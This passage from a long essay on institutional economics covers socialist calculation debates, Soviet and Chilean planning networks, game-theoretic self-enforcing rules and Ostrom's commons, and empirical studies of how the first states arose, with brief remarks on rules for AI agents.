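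Coase's answer was transaction costs. A carmaker avoids them by making its own seats instead of buying them, but it then has to supervise more people and will make more mistakes as it grows. Suppose transaction costs add $5 to each seat it buys, and organising the work itself adds $8 to each seat it makes. If the seats otherwise cost the same, it should buy them. The balance varies between industries. Coase pointed out that a Lancashire cotton weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit, arrangements that a single firm might have managed elsewhere.

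On this view, the choice between planning and markets is only a question of where planning should stop. Technology can move that point either way. Software favours larger firms if it lowers the cost of supervision, and smaller ones if it lowers the cost of finding and dealing with suppliers.

Mises anticipated the argument that a country can plan its economy because very large firms can plan theirs. A large firm can compare the performance of its departments because it knows what their labour and materials cost on the market. A firm that absorbed the whole economy would have no outside prices to use. This is a good reason not to treat large firms as small-scale proof that national planning works, but it does not show how large a firm can become before it has too few outside prices to make these comparisons.

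### Prices without a market

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a method that bears directly on Mises's claim. Plywood makers had asked him how to divide different kinds of wood among their machines, which worked at different speeds on each kind. He realised that many production problems had the same form, and found a general way to solve them. The method, now called linear programming, finds the best plan when each unit of a product uses a fixed amount of every resource and adds a fixed amount to the total value.

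Suppose a workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours of labour. A table takes two planks and one hour, and a chair takes one plank and one hour. The planner values a table at 3 and a chair at 2. If the workshop makes only tables, it runs out of planks after 50 tables, worth 150. If it makes only chairs, it runs out of labour after 80 chairs, worth 160. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, which uses all the planks and labour and is worth 180.

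If the workshop gets one more plank, it can make 21 tables and 59 chairs, worth 181 instead of 180, so an extra plank is worth 1. With an extra hour instead, it can make 19 tables and 62 chairs, also worth 181, so an hour is worth 1 too. Economists call these values shadow prices. Planners can use them to compare planks and hours in a common unit even though nobody has bought or sold either, which Mises had said planners could not do.

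So Mises was wrong to think that only exchange between owners could produce such values. But the planner still had to know how many planks a table takes, how many were in stock and how much a table was worth. Someone can check these things in a workshop, but planners for a whole country relied on reports from factory managers, who could get easier targets by understating what their factories could do. Kantorovich's method was most useful for limited problems, such as cutting materials with little waste and planning transport. Hungarian planners went further and used it, with a computer, to work out a five-year investment plan for the country's cotton fabric industry.

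In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that if he were redoing his old essay, he would ask Hayek, "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old computing device, and a poor one, because it works slowly, may swing back and forth without settling, and makes some people richer and others poorer whenever prices change.

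This answers the objection about computing but not the one about data, because someone has to write down the equations before a computer can solve them. It also gives up the best feature of his earlier scheme, in which the board needed to see only shortages and surpluses.

The rest of the essay is more cautious than that remark. Lange accepted that some economic problems were too complex for any computer, or too expensive to solve with one. He wanted to keep the market for consumer goods, and said the actual market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He thought the computer's special role was in long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions and large investments change those conditions. Building a television industry, for example, creates a demand for television sets. Planners could instead set a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and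 calculate shadow prices for the future. Lange's criticism of relying on current prices is reasonable, but calculating future shadow prices requires forecasts of technology and tastes, which are even harder to obtain than facts about the present.

### OGAS and the Soviet ministries

Soviet planners drew up balances of the supplies and uses of major goods and gave enterprises output targets, rather than using Lange's scheme or a single set of equations. In his 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, says the government set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. He recalls a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even computers would need 30,000 years to draw up a complete and consistent plan for the following year.

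From the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, promoted a national computer network to connect this system. It became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. Computers in enterprises would send information to regional centres linked to a main centre in Moscow. Planners could then work with recent figures instead of waiting for paper reports to pass through several offices. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, but dropped this part early on.

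The network would have been very expensive, and it threatened the agencies whose cooperation it needed. The planning agency, the statistical administration and the ministries each had a stake in controlling their own information. The finance minister opposed the project when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, discussed it in 1970. The leaders approved a smaller programme without the unified national network. Ministries then built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data with each other.

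OGAS thus failed before anyone could find out whether it would improve planning. Its history fits North's warning that people who gain from an existing arrangement may block its replacement. It also bears on Hayek's argument, because other officials have some of the knowledge a planner lacks and prefer not to share it, a point Hayek did not emphasise.

The later collapse of the Soviet economy is a better test of central planning in general than of Lange's proposal. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, no country ever put Lange's model into practice, not even Poland. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) write that the collapse discredited planning for over a generation.

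### Cybersyn in Chile

Chile tried something smaller and quite different. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising large parts of industry and had few people experienced in running it. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a system, which they called Cybersyn, to keep track of the new state enterprises.

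Factories reported figures such as output and absences by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages over wires. In Santiago, a computer program compared each figure with its usual range to look for signs of trouble. The designers wanted warnings to go first to the factory concerned, and to higher officials only if the factory had not solved the problem within a set time. Beer's team also worked on a model of the whole economy and built a prototype control room, which never went into regular use.

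Cybersyn left most problems to people on the spot, and did not calculate prices or tell each factory what to make. This design was consistent with part of Hayek's argument about local knowledge. But Cybersyn had no way to answer the questions that concerned Mises. A warning that output has fallen does not show whether the missing goods were worth producing, or whether another factory could have made better use of the materials.

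The telex network was more useful than the software. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, officials used the network to find out where goods were short and to direct the trucks that were still operating. Fast communication helped in this emergency, when priorities such as food and fuel were fairly obvious. Meanwhile, the economy suffered from high inflation and widespread shortages. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the new military government abandoned the project.

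## How rules can enforce themselves: game theory and the new institutional economics, 1960 to 2012

Hobbes's sovereign and Lange's planning board both depended on officials who would do as the rules required. From 1960, game theorists asked why such officials would obey. They found that people can hold each other to a rule without a central authority, provided that each expects the others to keep it and to punish those who don't. New institutional economists, who explain institutions largely by the transaction costs they save, used this idea to interpret medieval trade fairs. Elinor Ostrom found villages that had run their own pastures for centuries, and Kaushik Basu argued that even a state's power consists of what people expect each other to do.

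### Why enforcers enforce

In the sale of oranges by post, a fine above 2 makes honesty the better choice. But a bailiff has to collect the fine, and a cheat who owes 3 could offer the bailiff 1 to go away. A supervisor could dismiss bailiffs who take bribes, but then someone has to watch the supervisor. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast found that most writers on the rule of law avoid this problem. Some assume an authority that can already impose penalties and don't explain how anyone builds one. Others assume that people like fairness or obeying the law, without explaining why they do.

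The chain of supervisors can end if people supervise one another. Suppose bailiffs refuse bribes because the townspeople would shun them for taking one, and each townsperson shuns corrupt bailiffs because the neighbours would shun anyone who didn't. This is an equilibrium, and economists call such a rule self-enforcing. But a town in which nobody shuns corrupt bailiffs is also in equilibrium. A theory of self-enforcing rules therefore has to explain how people come to expect the same thing, and when the punishment they expect outweighs the gain from cheating.

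### Focal points and precedent

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students gave the same answer: under the clock at Grand Central Station, at noon. The public library at three o'clock would have worked just as well. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning one that stands out to both people and that each can expect the other to expect.

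Schelling also asked 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched an unknown partner. Thirty-six named heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they tossed coins. Heads has an advantage only because English speakers usually mention it first. Someone from a place without that habit could think about the problem indefinitely and do no better than chance.

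The philosopher David Lewis, whose definition of convention requires common knowledge, showed in 1969 how precedent can also coordinate people. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, both found the line engaged, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller should call back. Each time this worked, they had more reason to expect it to work again, and nobody had to announce the rule or enforce it.

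Announcements can also create focal points, as when a government tells people which side of the road to use. This kind of power takes little effort to use, but it only works when people want to match each other's choices. Someone who can get a payoff of 5 by cheating instead of 3 by being honest needs another reason to keep the rule.

### When repeated dealing keeps people honest

The further reason may be the prospect of next year's trade. Suppose the buyer orders oranges from the same seller every year, and each side is honest until the other cheats, then cheats from then on. Let *w* be the weight a trader puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is below 1 because people are impatient and the dealings may end. The payoff two years away has weight *w*², and so on.

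A trader who stays honest gets 3 every year, worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). A trader who cheats gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

| Weight on next year | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
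| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |

Repetition can keep traders honest only if they don't know in advance which deal will be their last. If they knew, both would cheat on that deal. Neither would then have anything to lose by cheating on the one before, and so on back to the first. Even when the dealings are open-ended, honesty is possible but not certain, because if both sides expect cheating, both will cheat every time. Game theorists have proved that patient players can sustain a very wide range of behavior, including patterns in which one side takes most of the gain, so people still need a focal point or a precedent to settle on a good outcome.

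Honesty can survive even when people keep changing partners. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, consider a community in which every trader knows whether the next partner broke the rules last time. A trader who cheats must behave honestly while being cheated once before the others will trust them again. With the orange payoffs, a cheater gains 2 this year and loses 3 the next, by getting 0 instead of 3, so cheating isn't worthwhile if *w* is at least 2/3. The next partner is willing to punish the cheater, partly because cheating them is profitable and partly because anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target, which is the circular enforcement that the town with the bailiffs needed.

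Self-enforcement fails if news of cheating does not spread. Milgrom and his co-authors imagine two endless lines of traders walking past each other in opposite directions. Nobody meets the same person twice, and the people a trader will meet later have heard nothing from those the trader has already met. What a trader does today therefore cannot affect any later payoff, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat every time, however much they care about the future.

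### A judge with no police

The fairs of Champagne, now in north-eastern France, inspired the model. Merchants from Flanders and Italy traded cloth and spices there in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. By the time a buyer found that the goods were bad, the seller might be hundreds of miles away. Milgrom and colleagues asked how a judge who could neither seize goods nor jail anyone could make such promises reliable.

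Their judge hears complaints and keeps a list of people who have not paid what they owe. Each trade has six steps. In terms of the orange payoffs, suppose that asking the judge about a partner costs 0.5, a complaint costs 1, the judge awards 3 to a victim, and *w* is 0.8. Traders who refuse to deal get 1 each, the same as when both cheat.

| Step | What happens | Why people do it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Each trader asks the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment | Others deal honestly only with traders who ask, and an honest trade is worth 2 more than no trade |
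| Trade | Both are honest if both have asked and have clean records; otherwise they refuse to deal | Cheating gains 2 but leads to a judgment of 3 |
| Complaint | A victim who asked beforehand may complain | The complaint costs 1 and brings in 3 |
| Judgment | The judge awards 3 if the complaint is true | The judge earns fees from traders who rely on the record |
| Payment | The cheat pays 3 or refuses | Refusing saves 3 but loses future trade worth 6 |
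| Record | The judge lists anyone who has refused to pay | Later traders avoid a person with no good name left to protect |

Each honest trade adds 2, less 0.5 for the query, which leaves 1.5 in every later round. Future trade is therefore worth 1.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 6. The award must lie between 2 and 6, because a smaller one would not deter cheating and a larger one would make the cheat give up trading rather than pay. Victims who expected no payment would not bother to complain.

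With the smallest award that deters cheating, the system works if *w* is at least 4/7. If queries were free, the threshold would be 1/2, the same as for two people who trade every year. The judge's list thus gives strangers, for a small fee, nearly the same reason to be honest as regular partners have.

The judge hears complaints only from traders who asked first, which gives each trader a reason to check a stranger's record. Without this rule, each would be tempted to rely on other traders' checks to deter cheats. The query fees also pay for the judge in years without disputes. If everyone follows the rules, nobody complains and these fees are the only cost. The system can also withstand strong temptation to cheat. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade and a complaint costs three times the profit from a deal, yet honesty is still an equilibrium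 if *w* is at least 0.9.

Now suppose the judge is dishonest and threatens to report a false judgment against a trader who doesn't pay a bribe. Milgrom and his co-authors describe an equilibrium in which this threat fails. Anyone who pays once can expect the same demand in every later round, so traders refuse to pay and skip the query, and the judge loses the fee. Milgrom and his co-authors concede that it is harder to stop a trader with a real unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it, because both of them gain and the next victim finds out too late. A list that anyone could inspect would make this kind of bribery harder.

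States eventually took over the enforcement of contracts. On this account, trade between strangers was already possible, and states made it easier, because merchants don't have to check every partner when a court can seize property.

### What the Champagne fairs were like

The model is much stronger than the historical evidence behind it. *The Medieval Law Merchant*, by the legal historian Emily Kadens, argues that medieval merchants had no uniform private law of their own. She traces the idea that they did largely to seventeenth-century English polemicists arguing over which courts should hear commercial cases. The fairs took place in or beside towns that already had courts. The lords who owned the fairs appointed officers to inspect goods, collect tolls and judge disputes, and local buyers and sellers far outnumbered the great merchants. Kadens's earlier paper, *Order within Law, Variety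 within Custom* (2004), argued that merchants' customs might well have failed without public police power behind them.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) write more bluntly in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that "there were no private judges." The wardens who judged disputes at the fairs were officials of the counts of Champagne, and by the 1260s they could fine and jail people and confiscate their goods. Merchants could also use town and church courts. One priory's court was so busy that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day of its week.

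The wardens sometimes banned debtors from the fairs, which resembles the judge's list in the model. Kadens gives this little weight because the bans became regular only in the 1260s and 1270s, when she thinks the fairs were already losing their importance. Edwards and Ogilvie date the decline later. They find that taxes from five of the fairs peaked at 8,383 livres in 1296 and fell to 3,320 by 1298–9, after French royal officials had arrested Flemish merchants and sold their goods. If they are right, the bans were in use while the fairs were thriving. But public officials imposed the bans and could also use force.

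The historians have shown that Champagne is poor evidence that the mechanism can work without a government. This does not show that the mechanism cannot work, since Milgrom and his co-authors called their model a stylization and had allowed that a judge might be a local official. The fairs seem to have used force against people within the count's reach and exclusion against those who had gone home. Their collapse after 1296 illustrates the danger North saw in relying on rulers.

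A second historical objection is that a reputation for cheating did not always ruin a trader. Kadens's later *Cheating Pays* (2019) describes Francis Newton, a London grocer whom the Court of Star Chamber fined £1,000 in 1622 for nearly a decade of giving short weight. More than a hundred people had given evidence in lawsuits about his dealings, and he had to apologise in front of his guild. His customers still stayed, merchants went on selling him sugar, and he died a man of property in 1630, though by any theory of reputation he should have been ruined.

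Kadens's explanation is that small cheats are hard to notice, easy to pass off as mistakes and often not worth a quarrel. In the model, a victim who has lost 0.1 will not pay 1 to complain if the judge awards only what was lost, so the cheating goes unrecorded. Newton's case suggests that even public exposure may not deter small cheats, because a customer who gets slightly short weight may still prefer a familiar shop. Reputation probably works better against a merchant who never delivers the goods.

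### Ostrom's villages

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who cannot easily walk away from each other, such as villagers who share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding another cow, although the grass will fail if everyone does. Many economists thought that only private ownership or government control could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared groups that had managed shared resources for a long time with others that had failed, and drew out eight principles that the lasting ones had in common:

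1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious breaches.
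6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups manage their own part within larger ones.

One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. In 1483 the villagers formed an association to regulate their shared alpine pasture, forests and waste land. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the alp in summer than they could feed through the winter. Villagers grew winter hay on their own plots, so neighbours could check each herd's limit. An official could fine anyone who exceeded the limit and keep half of the fine, which gave the official a reason to look for violations.

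The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, found a way to monitor each other with almost no extra effort. About 100 of them had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. They began drawing lots each September for their first sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that. A fisher whose turn had come for a good site would arrive early and notice any intruder. The others had reason to support a complaint, because their own turns were coming.

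Small first penalties make sense for people who have to go on living together. In the repeated sale of oranges, one breach ended cooperation forever. That threat works if nobody makes mistakes, but a herder who miscounts the cows once should not lose the pasture for life. A small fine also shows the herder that someone is watching and shows the others that the rule is still in force.

Two villages are too few to prove a general theory, but Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though they thought several needed to be more precise. The principles are easier to meet in a village like Törbel, where people knew exactly who the members were and could count their cows, than in a market of strangers.

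Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws on Ostrom's work to design rules for AI agents. Törnberg points out that reputation is weaker for agents because people can copy or replace them. An agent that can return under a new name loses nothing when a judge lists the old name. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for what their agents do.

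### Law as a shared list of wrongs

Villagers in Törbel could see what their neighbours counted as cheating. In a larger society people often disagree about this, which makes it harder for them to punish anyone together. In *What is Law?* (2010; journal version 2012), Hadfield and Weingast treat this disagreement as the problem that law solves. Their model has no police, so ordinary people do the punishing, for example by refusing to buy from a dishonest seller.

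Suppose a seller has two regular buyers and will become honest only if both boycott him. Boycotting costs each buyer 1 in lost purchases, and an honest seller would be worth 3 to each, so a buyer loses 1 by boycotting alone and gains 2 if both boycott. If *p* is the chance that the other buyer joins in, the expected gain from boycotting is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 1/3.

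Now suppose the seller sends bruised oranges. Both buyers may consider this cheating, but if each thinks there is only a one in four chance that the other agrees, neither boycotts. If a person or body they both follow has announced that bruised fruit counts as cheating, each can be fairly sure that the other will act, so both boycott. The announcement works as a focal point for punishment, without adding any penalty of its own.

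From this, Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that legal philosophers have long admired in law. If a rule is unclear or keeps changing, each buyer has to guess whether the other will join a boycott. Buyers will also stop accepting the losses from a boycott if the judge favours the other buyer or decides by private whim. The punishment therefore depends on clarity, stability and impartiality, whatever their moral value.

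Medieval Iceland came close to this arrangement. From about 930 it had an assembly and courts but no king or police. An official called the lawspeaker recited a third of the laws aloud each year. Courts could declare someone an outlaw, but the victim and his or her allies had to carry out the sentence. The system lasted more than three centuries. By the end a few powerful families dominated it, and their feuds led Icelanders to accept the rule of the Norwegian king in 1262–64.

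The model is less convincing for large groups. When there are only two buyers, each knows that a boycott will fail without them, but in a group of a thousand, each can keep buying and leave the boycott to the rest. People may join in because others would shun them if they didn't, because they enjoy punishing wrongdoers, or because they want to show that they still support the rules. Researchers have not settled which of these matters most.

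### The state as a set of beliefs

With police and prisons, the state can punish a seller without asking a thousand buyers to join a boycott. But the economist Kaushik Basu argued in 2000 that police officers and judges are players in the game too. A new law leaves everyone able to do whatever they could do before, but it can change what they expect each other to do. A driver slows down because she expects an officer to fine her, and the officer fines her because he expects trouble from his superiors if he doesn't. His superiors have similar expectations about the courts and the government. Basu concluded that the state is, in this sense, nothing more than a set of beliefs.

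Hume had said much the same in an essay, observing that the governed always outnumber their governors, who have only opinion to support them. Basu went further and concluded that no law can produce a pattern of behaviour unless it is an equilibrium for everyone, officials included. People could in principle have reached any such equilibrium without the law, although they might never have found it. That explains why a country can copy another's statutes word for word without changing how its officials behave.

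Basu's argument still allows for force. An officer has a gun, and a small group whose members trust one another can terrorise a much larger one that cannot organise. But somebody has to be willing to use the gun. The argument assumes that enforcers are people who could refuse, and machines might not refuse.

A judge of any kind must therefore make rulings that are well known and predictable as well as correct. People can act together on a ruling only if they have heard about it and know that others have too. Rulings must be predictable because a penalty that nobody foresaw cannot have deterred anyone. An AI judge might do well at both by publishing every decision immediately and treating like cases alike.

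It would still need people willing to act on its decisions, and even an eminent court can lack them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no right to imprison Samuel Worcester, a missionary who had lived among the Cherokee without a state licence. The ruling was public and clear, but Georgia's officials ignored it, President Andrew Jackson did not make them comply, and Worcester stayed in prison until the governor released him the following January.

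## Why the first governments arose: tests of cooperation against extraction, 1985 to 2023

Georgia could ignore the Supreme Court because its own officers ran the prison. Some social scientists think governments began with this kind of power, when armed people found they could live off what others produced. Others think people set up governments to solve shared problems, such as watering their fields. Economists have tested both accounts with evidence from ancient Iraq, more than a thousand pre-industrial societies and mines in eastern Congo, and the results partly conflict. The answer bears on whether rulers would lose power to software that did their government's useful work.

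### Protection rackets

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that European rulers of the past few centuries resembled protection racketeers more than parties to a social contract. A protection racketeer charges shopkeepers for keeping away trouble that would mostly come from him. The rulers needed money to fight their rivals, so they taxed the people they controlled and stopped anyone else from robbing them. Few of them meant to build a national state. Most of the political units in Europe in 1500 disappeared over the next few centuries, as stronger ones destroyed or absorbed them.

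Hobbes thought people would have good reason to trade obedience for protection, but Tilly doubted that anyone had sought their consent. He defined legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a decision. The Supreme Court lacked legitimacy in this sense in Georgia. Tilly added that authorities are much more likely to confirm the decisions of someone who controls substantial force.

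### Why a settled bandit takes less than everything

The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why it may be a mistake for a ruler who controls all the soldiers to take everything people have. Roving bandits take all they can carry, since the next gang will get whatever they leave. Farmers who expect this plant little, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can take a share every year, so he has a reason to care how much people grow.

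Suppose a village would harvest 100 sacks of grain if the farmers kept all of it, and the harvest falls in proportion to the share they expect to lose.

| Share the ruler takes | Harvest | Ruler gets | Farmers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking half. But once the farmers have brought in 50 sacks, the ruler could break the bargain and seize them all. The farmers would then stop planting, so the ruler would get 50 sacks now and nothing later. Taking 25 every year is worth 25/(1 − *w*), where *w* is again the weight on next year's payoff, and this is at least 50 if *w* is at least 1/2. If the ruler discounts the future only because of the risk of losing power, *w* is the chance of staying in power for another year. Taxing is then worth 250 sacks if that chance is 90 percent but only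 about 36 if it is 30 percent, in which case the ruler does better to loot.

The same reasoning applies to single possessions. If an ox is worth 10 sacks and brings in 2 sacks a year in tax, a ruler who expects to rule for ten years gains more by leaving it with its owner, while one who expects to rule for only three gains more by taking it.

A settled ruler may even spend some of the grain taken in tax on the village. Suppose guards who cost 5 sacks would keep out thieves and raise the possible harvest from 100 sacks to 140. If the ruler still takes half, the actual harvest rises from 50 to 70. The farmers keep 35 instead of 25, and the ruler has 30 left after paying the guards, up from 25. Olson called the ruler's stake in the whole territory's output an encompassing interest. This interest is limited because the ruler gets only 10 of the 20 extra sacks. The ruler therefore won't pay for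 guards who cost 15, although the village as a whole would gain 5.

### Unequal bargaining

People can also get rules that favour them without using soldiers, if they have less to lose from a failure to agree. In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight argued that institutions are by-products of conflicts over who gets what, and that inequalities of power settle these conflicts. For example, if a landowner and a tenant must agree on a rule for dividing the crop, and only the landowner has savings to live on if they fail, the tenant is likely to accept a rule that favours the landowner.

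| | Landowner gets | Tenant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that favours the landowner | 6 | 3 |
| Rule that favours the tenant | 3 | 6 |
| No agreement | 2 | 0 |

The landowner and the tenant can each accept the other's rule and get 3, or hold out for 6. If talks fail, the landowner gets 2 and the tenant gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the tenant gives way, holding out is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to the landowner, which is more than 3 if *q* is above 1/4. The tenant should hold out only if the landowner's chance of giving way is above 1/2. Landowners therefore have reason to hold out more often. Once everyone expects tenants to give way, a tenant who refuses alone goes hungry, so tenants follow the landowners' rule without anyone having to enforce it.

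In *Power and Political Institutions*, the political scientist Terry Moe complained that theories treated political institutions as structures of cooperation when they may also be structures of power. An economist could easily make the same mistake about this rule and conclude that people adopted it for their common good, because both sides are better off with it than with no rule.

### A river moves in Iraq

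Hume listed canals among the works that governments could organise. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) tested whether the need for canals helped to create some of the first states. By about 3000 BCE southern Iraq had become so dry that people could farm only near the rivers. Around 2850 BCE a river broke through its banks and took a new course downstream. Such shifts took only weeks and moved the water 30 to 40 kilometres on average. Farmers who lost their river could move away, become nomads or bring water by canal, but a long canal was possible only if several communities worked together.

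Governments should have formed where the river had moved away if they arise to solve shared problems, but where it still ran if they arise to seize harvests, since dry fields produce nothing to take.

Allen and his co-authors divided the plain into squares five kilometres across and compared 932 of them over five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They measured the change in squares that lost the river and subtracted the change in the other squares. This removes lasting differences between places and any change that affected the whole plain equally. Before the river moved, the two groups had followed similar trends.

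| Outcome | Effect of losing the river | Average over all five periods |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 percentage points | 6% |
| Canal within five kilometres | +12 percentage points | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +11 percentage points | 14% |
| Nearest city has tribute records | +21 percentage points | 19% |
| Palaces, temples and ziggurats in nearest city | +0.44 | 0.70 |

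Nearly all of the first effect came from new states such as Nippur, Adab and Umma, rather than the expansion of older ones such as Uruk. Losing the river raised the chance of belonging to a state by 22 percentage points where villages lay in a line that one canal could serve, but made no difference where each village would have needed its own canal.

The title *lugal*, or "big man", for the head of the ruling kin group appears in clay tablets only after the river moved. The tablets suggest that the *lugal* could not directly enforce orders on individuals, and relied on the heads of other kin groups to get canals dug and tribute paid.

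These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that states first formed wherever there was most to seize, but they are weaker evidence that people consented. A tablet that records tribute doesn't show whether the payer was willing, and the study counts tribute as present wherever any tablet survives in the nearest city. Only about five new states formed, so the hundreds of squares amount to far fewer independent cases, although the main result holds after correcting for similarity between neighbouring squares.

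Olson's settled bandit might also want canals. In the village above, if the river shifted away and a canal restored the harvest, the ruler's yearly income would rise from nothing to 25 sacks. But a bandit free to choose would have preferred land that still had a river. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that rulers looked for an existing harvest than against the idea that they built canals in order to tax the results.

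### Grain and cassava

According to a theory that goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus supported rulers and soldiers. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) argues that the kind of food mattered more than the amount. Farmers harvest grain in a short season and store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. Cassava, a root crop, is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest.

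They also argue that taxes can create the surplus. More food usually led to more people, so nothing was left over. Suppose 100 farmers grow 100 sacks of grain and need one each. A collector begins taking grain, and the population falls to 80. If the remaining farmers use the best land and grow 90 sacks, the collector can now take 10 every year without starving anyone.

To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used an atlas that ranks 1,248 mostly pre-industrial societies on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied mainly on cereals scored 0.70 levels higher on average. But rulers might have made their subjects grow cereals, so the economists also predicted each society's crop from how many more calories cereals could yield in its climate than roots or tubers. On this estimate, growing cereals raised a society by more than one level,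 for example from a tribe to a small chiefdom. The overall productivity of the land had no clear effect once they accounted for the calorie advantage of cereals.

Productive land is usually also good cereal land, with a correlation of almost 0.8 between the two measures, so the result depends heavily on places where they differ. The movement of maize, potatoes and other crops between continents after 1492 provides a second test, because it changed both measures in most countries. Hierarchy grew where cereals gained an advantage over roots and tubers, not simply where land became more productive.

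This is strong evidence against the theory that plentiful food was enough to produce rulers, but it doesn't show that rulers began as thieves. Mayshar and his co-authors acknowledge that grain might have led to hierarchy in other ways, such as by creating a need for leaders to run shared storehouses. Stored grain also attracts bandits, which gives farmers a reason to want protection. The direct evidence on taxes is thin, since it covers only 56 societies.

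### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Armed groups in eastern Congo have taken over many of a government's tasks within living memory, so researchers can interview people who were there, which they cannot do for the first governments. One of these groups, the NDC-R, taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages in 2017. It took a census, issued mining permits and charged businesses 10 percent of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the government's. It also had a logo, an anthem, and laws against theft and tax evasion.

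Sánchez de la Sierra (2018; journal version 2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, asked when such groups settle down. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages and used residents' memories to reconstruct what happened there and at 411 mines each year from 1995 to 2013. He compared coltan, an ore used in electronics, with gold. Coltan leaves the mine in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, which an armed group can easily stop and tax. A gold miner may produce only a few grams a day and can hide them.

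In 2000, demand for Sony's PlayStation 2 helped push the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram, before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Sánchez de la Sierra compared places with and without each mineral as world prices changed. The table shows the effect of a doubled price in percentage points, calculated from his estimates.

| | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
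|---|---|---|
| Armed group controls the mine | +5 | No clear effect |
| Armed group taxes output at the mine | +4 | No clear effect |
| Armed group controls the miners' home village | No clear effect | +8 |
| Armed group provides security in that village | No clear effect | +10 |

Armed groups settled where they could collect taxes. When they could not tax gold directly, they moved to the villages where miners' families spent the money, taxed the food markets there and set up offices to collect the revenue. The higher coltan price also led to more attacks, so groups often fought before they settled. The results show that taxes, guards and courts can appear without people agreeing to set them up.

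Households were better off under some of these groups. On an index based on cattle purchases, weddings and people moving in, villages gained 0.24 standard deviations under a militia and 0.32 under Congolese army units running their own rackets. They gained nothing measurable under groups from outside the area, which also collected taxes. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and soldiers caring more about the people they ruled. But most of the militias' effect came from regional ones, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases, so people can benefit from a ruler they don't consider legitimate.

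### Where the findings conflict

The findings from Iraq and Congo conflict most sharply. In Iraq, states appeared where the harvest had failed for lack of water, while in Congo, armed groups settled where there was more to tax. This may be partly because Congo already had thousands of armed men looking for income, while farmers in Iraq had kin groups that were used to settling disputes and sharing work. The Congolese groups could also copy existing or earlier governments. The NDC-R's system of tax tokens, for example, resembles one the Belgians used in colonial times. The Congo evidence shows that extraction can produce the basic functions of a state, but it doesn't show that the earliest states began that way.

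The cereal study conflicts less with the Iraqi one than it appears to. It compares regions that grew grain with regions that grew roots, whereas barley was the main crop across southern Iraq. Grain therefore cannot explain why states formed in one part of that plain and not another, but it may have made tribute practical once people had a reason to pay it. Both studies also identify individuals with a reason to act, which Elster found missing from many functional explanations. In the Iraqi study they are farmers who needed water, and in the cereal study they are rulers who wanted income.

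### Taking over the work without removing the ruler

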